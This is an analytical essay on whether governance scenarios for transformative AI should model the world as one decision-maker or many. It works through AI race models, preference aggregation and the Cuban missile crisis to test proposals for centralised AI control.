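# One actor or many: how governance scenarios for transformative AI model the world, and what that does to centralised solutions

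## One actor or many: what the choice of model means

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world economy and the balance of power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People who plan for it, in governments, universities and AI companies, write governance scenarios, which describe who builds the technology, how fast, under what rules and with what result. Each scenario rests on a model of who decides. A single-actor model treats a group (humanity, a state, a company) as one decision-maker with one set of goals. In a many-actor model, several decision-makers respond to one another, and those responses produce the outcome. The choice of model matters most for centralised solutions, which are proposals that need a single authority, project or binding agreement to steer AI development for everyone. Critics argue that single-actor models make these solutions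 look safer and easier to achieve than they are. Defenders answer that planners need simple models, that some groups do act as one, and that many-actor models can be too pessimistic.

One question brings out the difference: would the world pause AI development if it were dangerous?

### A pause for one, and a pause for several

If the world is a single decision-maker, it has to weigh benefits against harms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) does this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counting only the interests of people alive today. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence, if it goes well, brings medicine good enough to hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Suppose also that launching it has a probability x of killing everybody at once. Launching now then lengthens expected life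 whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be one third.

Waiting can also make the launch safer, so the decision-maker has to choose how long to wait. In Bostrom's model, it is best to launch at once or after a delay of less than ten years, unless the starting risk is very high and safety research is slow. Under many of his settings, it is best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, because researchers learn most about a system's safety once they have the system. The lone decision-maker therefore pauses if the danger is large enough and waiting reduces it fast enough, and the model gives the length of the pause.

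All this assumes that somebody can act on the answer. Bostrom concedes late in the paper that the analysis runs "as if the world had a knob for different dates", and that nobody has full control over when the technology arrives. He declines to draw policy recommendations from the model alone and lists ways in which a pause could backfire, all of which require more than one actor: work might move underground or to less scrupulous developers, an exemption for national security might push it into the military, and parties to an agreement might cheat or accuse each other of cheating.

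The answers change when the question is put to several decision-makers. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also preferred a slower pace but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Both men run frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* describes them as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would rather slow down but won't do it alone. By September, several more industry leaders had called for a slowdown. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that their proposals depended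 on mutual collaboration and, to an extent, on government regulation.

"Prisoner's dilemma" may be too strong a term for this. In that game each player does better by racing whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium (a set of choices from which no actor gains by departing alone) is for everybody to race. Hassabis, however, described a willingness to back a pause if the others joined. If every developer and government felt that way, a universal pause would be an equilibrium too, and they would then need verification, a way to check that the others were keeping the agreement. But it is far from clear that they all feel that way. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, reports that Chinese experts took the American calls for a slowdown as another attempt to contain China. It also reports that Mike Johnson,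 the Speaker of the US House, ruled out a moratorium because America would lose its edge over China.

### What "one" and "many" refer to

People in this debate use "one" and "many" for three different things and switch between them. The first is the number of actors in a model, which the modeller chooses. The second is the number of actors that will hold decisive power in the future, which is a fact about the world. An outcome is unipolar if one actor holds decisive power and multipolar if several do. The third is the number of actors one would like to hold such power, which is a question of values.

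These come apart easily. A model with ten racing companies can end with one of them on top, which makes it a many-actor model of a unipolar outcome. A strategist who imagines humanity choosing its future like a single person may conclude that humanity should keep power widely spread. Somebody else may want a world authority precisely because a many-actor model has convinced them that rivals cannot restrain themselves. So it is no objection to a single-actor model that its author dislikes concentrated power, and a taste for world government does not commit anyone to single-actor reasoning. (Whether unipolar or multipolar outcomes are safer is a further dispute, which comes up with proposals for one project to act for the whole world.)

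The single decision-maker can be humanity, as in Bostrom's calculations, or a state, as in much talk of foreign policy, where commentators ask what "China" wants. The political scientist Graham Allison used three models of the Cuban missile crisis to challenge the habit of treating a state as one actor. A model in which the United States and China bargain has two actors for questions about the world, but only one for questions about how Washington will behave, because it leaves out everything that goes on between the White House, Congress and the companies.

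The actors in a scenario can also be companies. The LessWrong essay *AI researchers don't understand the state* criticises people who picture the future of AI as a game between AI companies, with governments in the background. On that view, it makes sense to join the most responsible company and help it win, but the winner must then somehow stop everyone else on Earth from building AI irresponsibly. This model already has several actors, and adding more companies would not fix its flaw, which is that it doesn't treat governments, with their armies and police, as actors.

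The single actor can also be "AI" itself. *AI Is Not a Unitary Actor*, by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, criticises an interim report from the United Nations' advisory body on AI for treating it this way. Bryson argues that AI is a set of programming techniques and digital services, so it is meaningless to ask what "AI" will do or to look for singular solutions to governing it. Her stronger point is that talking about AI as one agent draws attention away from the responsibility of the people who develop, deploy and use particular systems. Her argument against singular solutions is weaker, because a threat with many sources may still call for a common rule, and Bryson herself lists matters, such as a wealth tax, that need something near global consensus. Some AI systems also appear to be a single actor despite having many parts. *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, by Boer and Sileno, gives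 the example of Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Viewers saw one contestant, although Watson was a coalition of question-answering components competing to produce the highest-scoring response. Treating Watson as one contestant still worked well for predicting what it would do next on the show.

### The singleton

Some of the appeal of single-actor thinking comes from Bostrom's older idea of a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. It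 could also have no ruler, for example if every advanced culture came to hold the same values. Or people might adopt a moral code that requires them to favour fellow followers, and once enough people followed it and could monitor compliance, the rest would find it in their interest to join. People inside a singleton may pursue quite different goals, as they do in a liberal democracy. All of these singletons can solve global coordination problems.

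A singleton appeals to people who worry about dangerous technology because it would have no rivals to race. In an arms race, each side builds because the other does, and both pay for the build-up even if war never comes. Bostrom argues that a singleton could also prevent a scramble for the resources of space, stop one state or clique from using a decisive technological lead to harm everyone else, and block evolutionary pressures that push civilisation towards a future nobody would choose.

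He acknowledges that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. At present, a country that adopts a ruinous economic system falls behind others and loses people to emigration, but it also picks up inventions from abroad and can imitate better-run neighbours. A bad singleton would face no such correction, and with good enough surveillance it might last for ever.

A singleton is a kind of world, though, and defining it doesn't settle how to model the world as it is now. According to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, a singleton requires humanity to behave roughly like a coherent agent. Humanity doesn't yet behave this way, so a scenario in which "humanity sets up a world authority to end the race" assumes the ability to coordinate that the authority is supposed to provide. Many actors, each with something to lose, would have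 to create the singleton. Bostrom warns that an attempt by one nation or group to create it by force, against opponents with significant power, could be costly and risky.

### When a group counts as one

Modellers call it aggregation when they replace many actors' goals and choices with those of one imagined actor. This is sound when the members share goals on the question at hand, one person or body makes the decision, and the members carry it out. For example, suppose a company's board votes to delay a product. Some engineers may think the board is wrong, but if they all want the company to survive, the board has the final say, and work stops, then "the company decided to wait" leaves out nothing a forecaster needs.

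Each condition can fail by itself. A thousand drivers in a traffic jam all want it to clear, but none of them can decide that it will. A government can sign a treaty while its own laboratories carry on as before. Obedience can replace shared goals, as in an army, but then the model describes what the commander wants and fails if the soldiers stop obeying. The number of actors also depends on the decision being modelled. A company may be one actor when it sets a price and four or five when it decides whether to release a risky model.

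Humanity as a whole occasionally comes close to meeting the conditions, and the usual example is the eradication of smallpox. With AI, the first condition is already a problem, and not only because people disagree.

### Three parties and no answer

Three hypothetical governments are choosing between a pause in AI development, a race, and a joint project to build the technology together. The first leads the field. It prefers a race, which it expects to win, then a pause, which would freeze its lead, and last a joint project, which would give away its secrets. The second is behind. It prefers the joint project, which would give it access, then a race, in which it might catch up, and last a pause, which would keep it behind. The third mainly fears an accident.

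| Government | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Race | Pause | Joint project |
| Follower | Joint project | Race | Pause |
| Cautious | Pause | Joint project | Race |

Leader and Follower prefer a race to a pause, Leader and Cautious prefer a pause to a joint project, and Follower and Cautious prefer a joint project to a race. Each option therefore beats one of the others by two to one and loses to the other by the same margin, so the majority's preferences form a circle. Although each government ranks the three options consistently, there is no answer to what they want as a group, and collecting more information about their wishes will not produce one.

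If the three governments vote anyway, first on two options and then on the winner against the third, whichever option the chair holds back for the second round will win, so in practice the chair decides. If each government has a veto instead, the option already in place stays, because every change makes at least one of them worse off. A race under way when the talks begin will therefore continue after they end. An analyst could avoid the circular result by scoring how much each option is worth to each government and adding up the scores, which always gives a best total or a tie. But the result depends on how much each government's stake counts against the others', which is a large part of what they are arguing about.

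*Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (Kirman, 1992) recalls the economist Duncan Black's result that circles do not arise if preferences are "single-peaked", meaning that the options lie along a line and each party likes them less the further they are from its favourite. If the joint project sits between pausing and racing, Follower and Cautious already fit this pattern, but Leader does not, because it ranks the middle option last. If Leader came to prefer sharing to stopping, swapping its second and third choices, the joint project would beat both alternatives and the group would have a clear preference. One government's view of one option can therefore determine whether the group has a clear preference, and a model that begins with "the group's goal" cannot represent that view.

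### The representative consumer

Economists have already had this argument. For decades macroeconomists wrote models in which one "representative" consumer stood in for millions of households. Alan Kirman attacked the practice, arguing that people who each consistently pursue their own interests need not behave collectively like one such person. Even if they do today, a policy change that affects them differently may mean the old representative no longer represents them. Kirman also cites an example in which the representative prefers situation A to situation B while every individual it represents prefers B to A. And when such a model fails a test against data, the economist cannot tell whether the theory of behaviour was wrong or the assumption of a single consumer was. On Kirman's account, economists kept the device because they wanted models that were built up from individual choices and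 had one stable equilibrium. No reasonable assumptions about separate individuals would ensure such an equilibrium, so they assumed a representative individual whose behaviour would.

Later work has mostly weakened the case for representative agents. An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, simulated an economy of varied households and found that a representative agent could reproduce its totals only with bizarre or unstable preferences. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, proved that a representative agent whose preferences have the same form as the members' exists only under very restrictive conditions. This result holds for private goods and, in a somewhat looser form, for shared goods.

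Their simplest example concerns attitudes to risk. Economists often describe a person's caution by one number, a, which stays the same however large the reward x. Average the utilities of several such people, giving person i the weight λᵢ, and the group's caution comes out as

Σ λᵢ aᵢ x^(−aᵢ) ÷ Σ λᵢ x^(−aᵢ),

which changes with x unless all the aᵢ are equal. For two people with a = 0.2 and a = 0.8, weighted equally, it is 0.5 when the reward is 1 and about 0.24 when the reward is 100. The pair gets bolder as the prize grows, though neither member does. This bears directly on the pause, because one version of Bostrom's timing model gives its decision-maker just such a fixed number, 0.26. A world of people with different attitudes to risk has no such number. The damage to his results may be modest, since adding risk aversion lengthened his waiting times only somewhat. He also discusses openly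 the conflict between the old and sick, who have reason to want an early launch, and the young and healthy, who can afford to wait.

The parallel is limited by the number of actors. Kirman reports that when a great many people differ enough, their individual jumps and oddities can sometimes cancel out, making total demand smooth. A handful of frontier developers and two or three governments are too few for that, so one odd decision by one of them can determine the outcome.

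### The case for simple models

The best defence of single-actor models accepts nearly all of this. In *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) grants that humanity is "not a coherent agent". But he replies that the same is true of every collective, and people still speak usefully of a company's interests or a country's priorities. The point of taking humanity's perspective is to ask what people could accomplish if they acted together, and what responsibilities they share. Judging whether a race is wasteful, and how wasteful, requires some idea of what the racers could have had instead.

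Careful economists use the single decision-maker in this way, to set a target, and then model many actors to show why the target is missed. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) first work out how fast society as a whole should adopt a risky new technology while it is still learning about the dangers, and find that adoption should be gradual at first and faster later. They then let firms choose for themselves and find that adoption is inefficient when firms ignore part of the damage they do to others. Applying the same regulation to every sector helps but generally does not make adoption optimal.

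Single-actor models are also tractable. Bostrom could add safety testing, changing death rates and several phases of research to his because he had only one set of preferences to track. With five developers and three governments, he would have had to guess at eight sets, and at what each actor thought of the others. Many-actor models leave things out too. Kirman noticed that economists who turned to game theory often made all the players identical, so they were in effect still modelling a representative agent. In a model of a one-off race with no inspectors and no way for the players to make promises, cooperation will fail, but only because the assumptions rule it out.

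The defence does not justify treating the target as a forecast. Bostrom makes a similar simplification when he treats the arrival of superintelligence as a single launch, because he thinks the basic considerations are clearer that way and should carry over to messier cases. Sometimes they will, but whether they carry over from one actor to several needs to be checked case by case. Eight cases, some historical and some still imaginary, allow that check. For each, one can compare the predictions of a single-actor model and a many-actor model and, where the outcome is known, see which came closer. The practical question is then whether the proposed centralised solution still looks achievable and safe once the other actors are included.

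## A race between AI developers, solved for one decision-maker and for several

The first case is a race to build powerful AI. Nobody has finished such a race yet, so we can't check predictions against an outcome, but we can solve a model of it, first for one decision-maker and then for several. Later work often returns to the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

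Each team in the model has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. Its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

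### From one decision-maker to two teams

Put one decision-maker in charge of all the teams and the danger disappears. The only cost of going slowly in this model is that somebody else may get there first. Without a rival there is no such cost, so the decision-maker picks s = 1. (Bostrom's lone decision-maker accepted some risk because waiting cost lives, a cost this model leaves out.)

Now suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader's safety level is s, the follower can win only with a level below s − D. Winning is therefore worth at most about s − D to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, since the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower then gets 1 − e. Competing pays when

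s − D > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > D/e.

So the follower stops competing once the leader's safety is no higher than D/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, and picks s = min(1, D/e). This is also the paper's solution. (Strictly, the game has other equilibria with even less safety, in which the follower cuts so many corners that it would regret winning. The paper leaves these out.)

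With a lead of D = 0.3 and enmity of e = 0.5, the leader chooses s = 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If enmity rises to e = 1, the leader chooses s = 0.3 and the chance is 70%. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can choose total safety.

The 40% risk benefits neither team. The race gives the leader an expected payoff of 0.6 and the follower 0.3. If the follower stood aside while the leader finished at full safety, they would get 1 and 0.5. Both would prefer that, but once the leader slowed to s = 1, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.7, which is worth more to it than 0.5. The leader expects this, so it doesn't slow down.

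### The terms of a merger

Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or agreeing on common aims, and they think the most useful way to cut the number of teams is to encourage mergers. They do not work out what a merger would have to offer each side. The illustrative calculation below uses their model but is not from their paper.

Suppose the two teams, with D = 0.3 and e = 0.5, form a joint project that runs at full safety and at the leader's capability. The leader's aims prevail with probability p and the follower's with probability 1 − p. The merger is then worth p + (1 − p)(1 − e) = 0.5 + 0.5p to the leader, and (1 − p) + p(1 − e) = 1 − 0.5p to the follower. The follower always gets at least 0.5, more than the 0.3 it expects from the race. The leader expects 0.6 from the race, so it does at least as well by merging if p is 0.2 or more. Both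 teams would therefore accept a wide range of deals, from p = 0.2 to p = 1, and someone who treats them as one actor would probably end the analysis here.

But each team can join the project and secretly run another one. The leader's secret project would need only slightly less caution than the joint one to finish first, so cheating would give the leader almost 1, which is more than 0.5 + 0.5p for every p below 1. If p is 1, the leader has no reason to cheat, but the follower does, because it gets 0.5 from the merger and could get almost 0.7 from a secret project. For every p, therefore, at least one team gains by cheating undetected.

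Verification removes the gain from cheating if each team can spot the other's secret project in time and both then go back to racing. A cheat then gets only the race payoff, 0.6 for the leader or 0.3 for the follower, which is no better than the merger for any p of at least 0.2. Detection does not have to be certain. The leader stays honest if the chance of detection is at least 1.25(1 − p), and the follower if it is at least 1.25p − 0.75. At p = 0.8 both thresholds are 25%, but at p = 0.5 the leader's is 62.5%. An even split is therefore much harder to police than one that reflects the leader's advantage, though it may look fairer.

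The result also depends on the joint project being no faster than the leader alone. If pooling the teams' work raised the joint project's capability by 0.1, then at p = 0.8 neither team would gain by cheating, even without inspectors, because a secret project would have to cut too many corners to win. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes another pact that can enforce itself, in which the leader shares technical discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return. When the rewards for coming first are high, the pact's success depends on the gap between leader and laggard.

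### More teams and more information

In the 2013 paper's model of larger races, each team draws its capability at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Safety only ranges from 0 to 1, so when µ is large, capability matters more than skimping on safety. The teams may know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everybody's.

Take the case where they know nothing. If one of n identical teams trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth se. Against this, it has a 1/n chance of being the winner anyway, and then suffers ε of extra risk. The two balance at s = µ/(en), or total safety if that comes to more than 1. A team that knows only its own capability x picks s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a limit of 1. When everybody's capability is known, the leader's safety is D/e as before, with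 D the gap between the top two teams. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | Maximum capability µ | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | All known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but the last two rows show an exception. When skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

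Ignorance is always the safest of the three information conditions. At high enmity, the race is most dangerous when everybody's capability is public, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. When enmity and µ are both low, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, as in the third row. Taken at face value, these results count against asking developers to be more open about their progress.

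Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, trace the result to the extreme assumption that even the slightest lead guarantees a win. In their model, luck also matters, so a small lead only improves a team's odds. Publishing capabilities then leads teams that find they are close together to take fewer precautions, and teams that find they are far apart to compete less. In races where small leads are not decisive, the second effect is often larger, which makes public information safer than private. They also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. When losers can cause disasters too, the risk rises, partly because losers tend to be the teams that skimped on safety and partly because each team leaves safety to the others.

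### Races in which rivals can respond

Teams in the 2013 model choose once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets two states learn about a technology over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, if it has learned enough, deploy a less powerful version that it understands better. The paper examines the safest equilibrium.

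Making the powerful version safer can increase the overall risk. In one example, with enmity at 0.3 and one state ahead, both states deploy at the limit of their knowledge if doing so carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above about 20%, both hold off while the gap between them lasts. A safety breakthrough that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to deploy at that limit instead of holding off. Larger improvements eventually reduce the overall risk.

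They also find that a close race can be safer than an unequal one. In the two-team model above, the risk is greatest when D is near zero. In their model, if enmity is high and the laggard's cruder technology has a decent chance of working, the laggard gambles while it is behind and becomes more careful if it catches up. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is hopelessly weak, a close race is more dangerous. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that people behave like the gambling laggard. In its experiment, human players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done. But behaviour in a laboratory game may not carry over to companies with billions of dollars at stake.

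If rivals can respond to each other, they can also threaten each other, and this can hold a slowdown together. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, have two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can strike and end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. What happens depends on a summary measure of how dangerous it is to race:

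- below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and two level firms cannot sustain a permanent slowdown;
- between that and (1 − g)α, racing and "pacing" (keeping level with safety research) are both equilibria;
- above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium and all-out racing no longer is.

The lower limit is the level of risk at which two evenly matched firms would earn the same whether both raced or both paced. Below it, someone who owned both firms and had to choose between those two plans would also race, so rivalry does no extra harm. At high risk, the single-actor and many-actor models both allow restraint. The models differ in the middle range, where the joint owner would pace but two separate firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other. In one example from this range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of initial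 profit instead of 0.3448. This loss of about 1.5% is small but enough to keep the leader racing.

Firms can sustain pacing there by threatening to race forever if either one cheats. The threat weakens when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats builds a lead before its rival can react. In the middle range, pacing survives only if cheating is detected quickly enough. Similarly, an earlier paper by the same economists, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), finds that with very noisy monitoring there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Every equilibrium has this outcome if each firm has too little trust that its rival is rational.

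This is compatible with the 2013 finding that information is dangerous, because the two results concern different situations. A team that learns its rival's capability before making its only choice can use that knowledge only to decide how much to skimp on safety. When teams choose repeatedly, knowing what a rival is doing also makes cheating unprofitable. Teams would get only the useful information if an inspector could confirm that a rival was keeping to an agreed pace without revealing how close behind it was.

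### How much coordination could gain

In the economics paper *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that all firms race once their number passes a critical level, even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. In their model, the firms share a fixed pool of resources, and splitting it among more firms moves resources from safety to speed.

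Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three companies. In the model, the companies take 18 months to get through the dangerous period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outdoes human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. A company on its own will not go that slowly, because slowing down removes only its own share of the danger and also puts it at a disadvantage in competing for customers. It would accept one more month of delay only if that month removed 33 times as much danger as the common rule would require.

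These numbers describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that the companies race at the assumed speed. The comparisons are more informative than the levels. If a common rule can delay arrival by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe is still 47%, so most of the benefit in this scenario comes from a delay of years. If only one company adopts the slow pace, its rivals slow down too, but not to the same pace. If every company has to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54%, because the companies offset some of the extra safety by racing harder.

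Gan also describes how companies could reach the slow pace without jointly deciding on it. If every company published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, each would bear the full danger its work added, and all would choose to slow down. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Even so, an outcome that a single decision-maker would choose may be achievable without one.

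### When each team is one mind

Some recent models replace the companies with states. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give two states a choice between pausing and racing, with a 15% chance of disaster if a racer wins. They set the value of a safe win at 1 and call the loss from a disaster C. If the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and luck plays a small part, their formulas make a mutual pause stable once C is above about 1.6. Once C is above about 8.9, pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Between those values, both states prefer pausing together to racing together, but each needs to trust the other to pause. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, likewise argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma for states, though it is usually described as a prisoner's dilemma.

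Making a disaster cost more than victory is worth is less of a departure from the 2013 model than Roussel and colleagues suggest. Only the relative sizes of the payoffs matter, and in a winner-takes-all race a cost of C is equivalent to an enmity of 1/(1 + C), so C = 1.6 is the same as e = 0.38. Luck and the all-or-nothing choice about safety are what change the answer. In the 2013 model, two equally capable teams always end up with no safety at all, however small their enmity, because the tiniest cut in precautions wins the race. They can avoid this if luck plays some part and they cannot trim safety a little at a time.

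All these models treat each team as a single decision-maker. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another two-player race model, concedes that the real race may also involve private companies and smaller states. Adding them would help, but each new player would still be a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues admit the deeper difficulty that a ruling party trying to win the next election may act against the nation's long-term interest. This difficulty also affects their own evidence that states increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters, opinion polls and summits as well as government measures, but the people who sign letters and answer polls mostly don't decide whether a state races.

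Even in the two-team race, it matters who makes the follower's decisions. The leader sets its safety level at D/e, where D is its lead and e is the follower's enmity; its own enmity has no effect. The follower might be a company whose executives cannot bear to lose (e = 1) but whose researchers mind much less (e = 0.4). With a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70% if the executives set the safety level and 25% if the researchers can refuse to cut corners. Averaging the two groups gives an enmity of 0.7 and a 57% chance of disaster, which is wrong in both cases. The leader therefore has to work out which group is in charge before deciding how careful to be.

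## The Cuban missile crisis: when a government is not one mind

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union each had to work out who was making the other side's decisions, and a wrong answer could have started a nuclear war. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy met secretly for a week with a group of advisers known as the ExCom, then announced a naval blockade of the island on 22 October. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Historians now have recordings of the ExCom's meetings and many Soviet files, so they can compare the models with what happened, which nobody can yet do for an AI race.

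Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969) explained the American blockade three times, each time with a different model. His book *Essence of Decision* (1971) applied the three models to Soviet decisions as well.

In the rational-actor model, a state is a single actor that lists its options, estimates the consequences of each and picks the one that best serves its goals. An analyst who uses this model works backwards from a nation's action and concludes that the nation must have had a goal that the action served well.

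In the organisational model, a government is a loose alliance of organisations with their own routines, and leaders can choose only from what those organisations already know how to do. In 1914 the Tsar could order full mobilisation or none, because the Russian army could not mobilise in part. An organisation's recent behaviour is usually the best guide to what it will do next.

In the bargaining model, the actors are individual officials with different jobs, beliefs and amounts of power. They push for different things, and the result may be something none of them wanted.

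### Why the missiles went to Cuba, and why they were easy to see

If the Soviet Union is treated as a single rational actor, it had several possible reasons for sending the missiles. It had far fewer missiles that could reach America than America had aimed at it, and medium-range missiles in Cuba would narrow the gap cheaply. They might also deter another American-backed invasion like the failed Bay of Pigs landing in 1961, and strengthen Khrushchev's bargaining position over Berlin. Allison's book chose the missile gap as the explanation. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, object that a rational actor can have several goals at once, so defending Cuba may have been part of the reason even if there were better ways to do it.

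The organisational model helps explain why Khrushchev had these missiles to send. Until 1960 the Soviet Ground Forces controlled the country's missiles, and they were preparing for a war in Europe. They had little interest in intercontinental missiles, but Allison notes that the Soviet Union deployed enough medium-range ones to destroy its European targets three times over. This doesn't explain the decision to move some of them to Cuba.

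The Soviet files contain little evidence of what the bargaining model would predict, a coalition in Moscow whose members each wanted the deployment for their own reasons. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked from those files, trace the idea to Khrushchev himself. He pressed it on his colleagues in May 1962 over the doubts of Anastas Mikoyan, a senior member of the leadership, and they approved it. The rational-actor model therefore comes closest to explaining the decision, as long as the actor is Khrushchev rather than the Soviet Union as a whole.

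The model does much worse at explaining how the Soviets concealed the missiles. The Soviet military took great care to keep the voyage secret. It hid soldiers below decks, issued them winter clothing and named the operation after a Siberian river. In Cuba, however, crews laid out the launch sites in their usual pattern, in plain view from the air. A single actor that cared that much about secrecy at sea should have cared about it on land too. One can rescue the model by supposing that Khrushchev wanted the Americans to find the missiles, or valued speed over concealment, but nearly any behaviour can be made to look rational that way.

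The simpler, organisational explanation is that the crews built the sites as they had learned to build them at home, though Bendor and Hammond allow that the layout may also have had sound engineering reasons. Khrushchev had also received bad advice from Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, the head of the rocket forces, who had visited Cuba and reported that palm trees would hide the missiles. Mikoyan, who knew the island, did not believe it. After Kennedy's speech, American photographs showed the crews adding camouflage, so they could have done more to hide the sites earlier.

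### Why Kennedy chose a blockade

The ExCom considered six options: doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, an invasion, an air strike on the missile sites, and a blockade. The rational-actor explanation is that the blockade was the best of these. Doing nothing would make American warnings worthless. Diplomacy would take too long, and Castro did not control the missiles. An invasion or an air strike would kill Soviet troops and invite retaliation in Berlin or Turkey. The blockade showed resolve, left Khrushchev to make the next move and kept the stronger options in reserve.

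Allison points out that most of the ExCom, including Kennedy, at first preferred an air strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force had no plan for one, so it adapted an existing plan for a general attack on Cuba, which also covered airfields and storage depots, and estimated that it would need at least 500 sorties. Its commander would not promise that a limited strike would be more than 90% effective, partly because American manuals classed the missiles as "mobile". Closer study in the second week showed that moving them took six days. On this account, the manuals' classification was part of the reason the government chose a blockade over an air strike.

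The president was also more inclined to trust the blockade's supporters than the advocates of an air strike, who included the military chiefs and the head of the CIA. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, at first argued that the missiles made little military difference. When he saw that the president wanted a strong response, he took up the blockade as the least dangerous one available. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, compared a surprise air strike to Pearl Harbor, and the president's aide Theodore Sorensen also supported the blockade.

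Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, answers that the president had chosen most of these people and decided whose advice to hear. Kennedy himself ruled out inaction and purely diplomatic protest at the start, which Krasner considers the most important decision of the crisis. Another president might have decided differently. Krasner also finds Allison's examples of bureaucratic influence weaker than they look. For instance, ten days passed between the decision to send a U-2 over western Cuba and the flight that found the missiles. Krasner attributes five of those days to a dispute between the CIA and the Air Force over who should fly the plane, and the rest to engine failure and bad weather.

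Krasner also doubts that a better estimate from the Air Force would have changed the decision. Kennedy could still order a strike if the blockade failed, and after the Bay of Pigs he had reason to distrust confident military forecasts. Later evidence supports Krasner's view, since it showed that American photography had found only 33 of the 42 medium-range missiles on the island, so even a perfect strike on every known missile would have left nine.

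In the bargaining model, people give something up to get agreement, but Bendor and Hammond also find no sign that Kennedy preferred another option and accepted the blockade as a compromise. His advisers may have shared his goals and disagreed about which option would achieve them. In that case they were trying to persuade him, and he changed his mind. An outsider who modelled the American government as a single actor, Kennedy, with good but imperfect advice, would have lost little accuracy.

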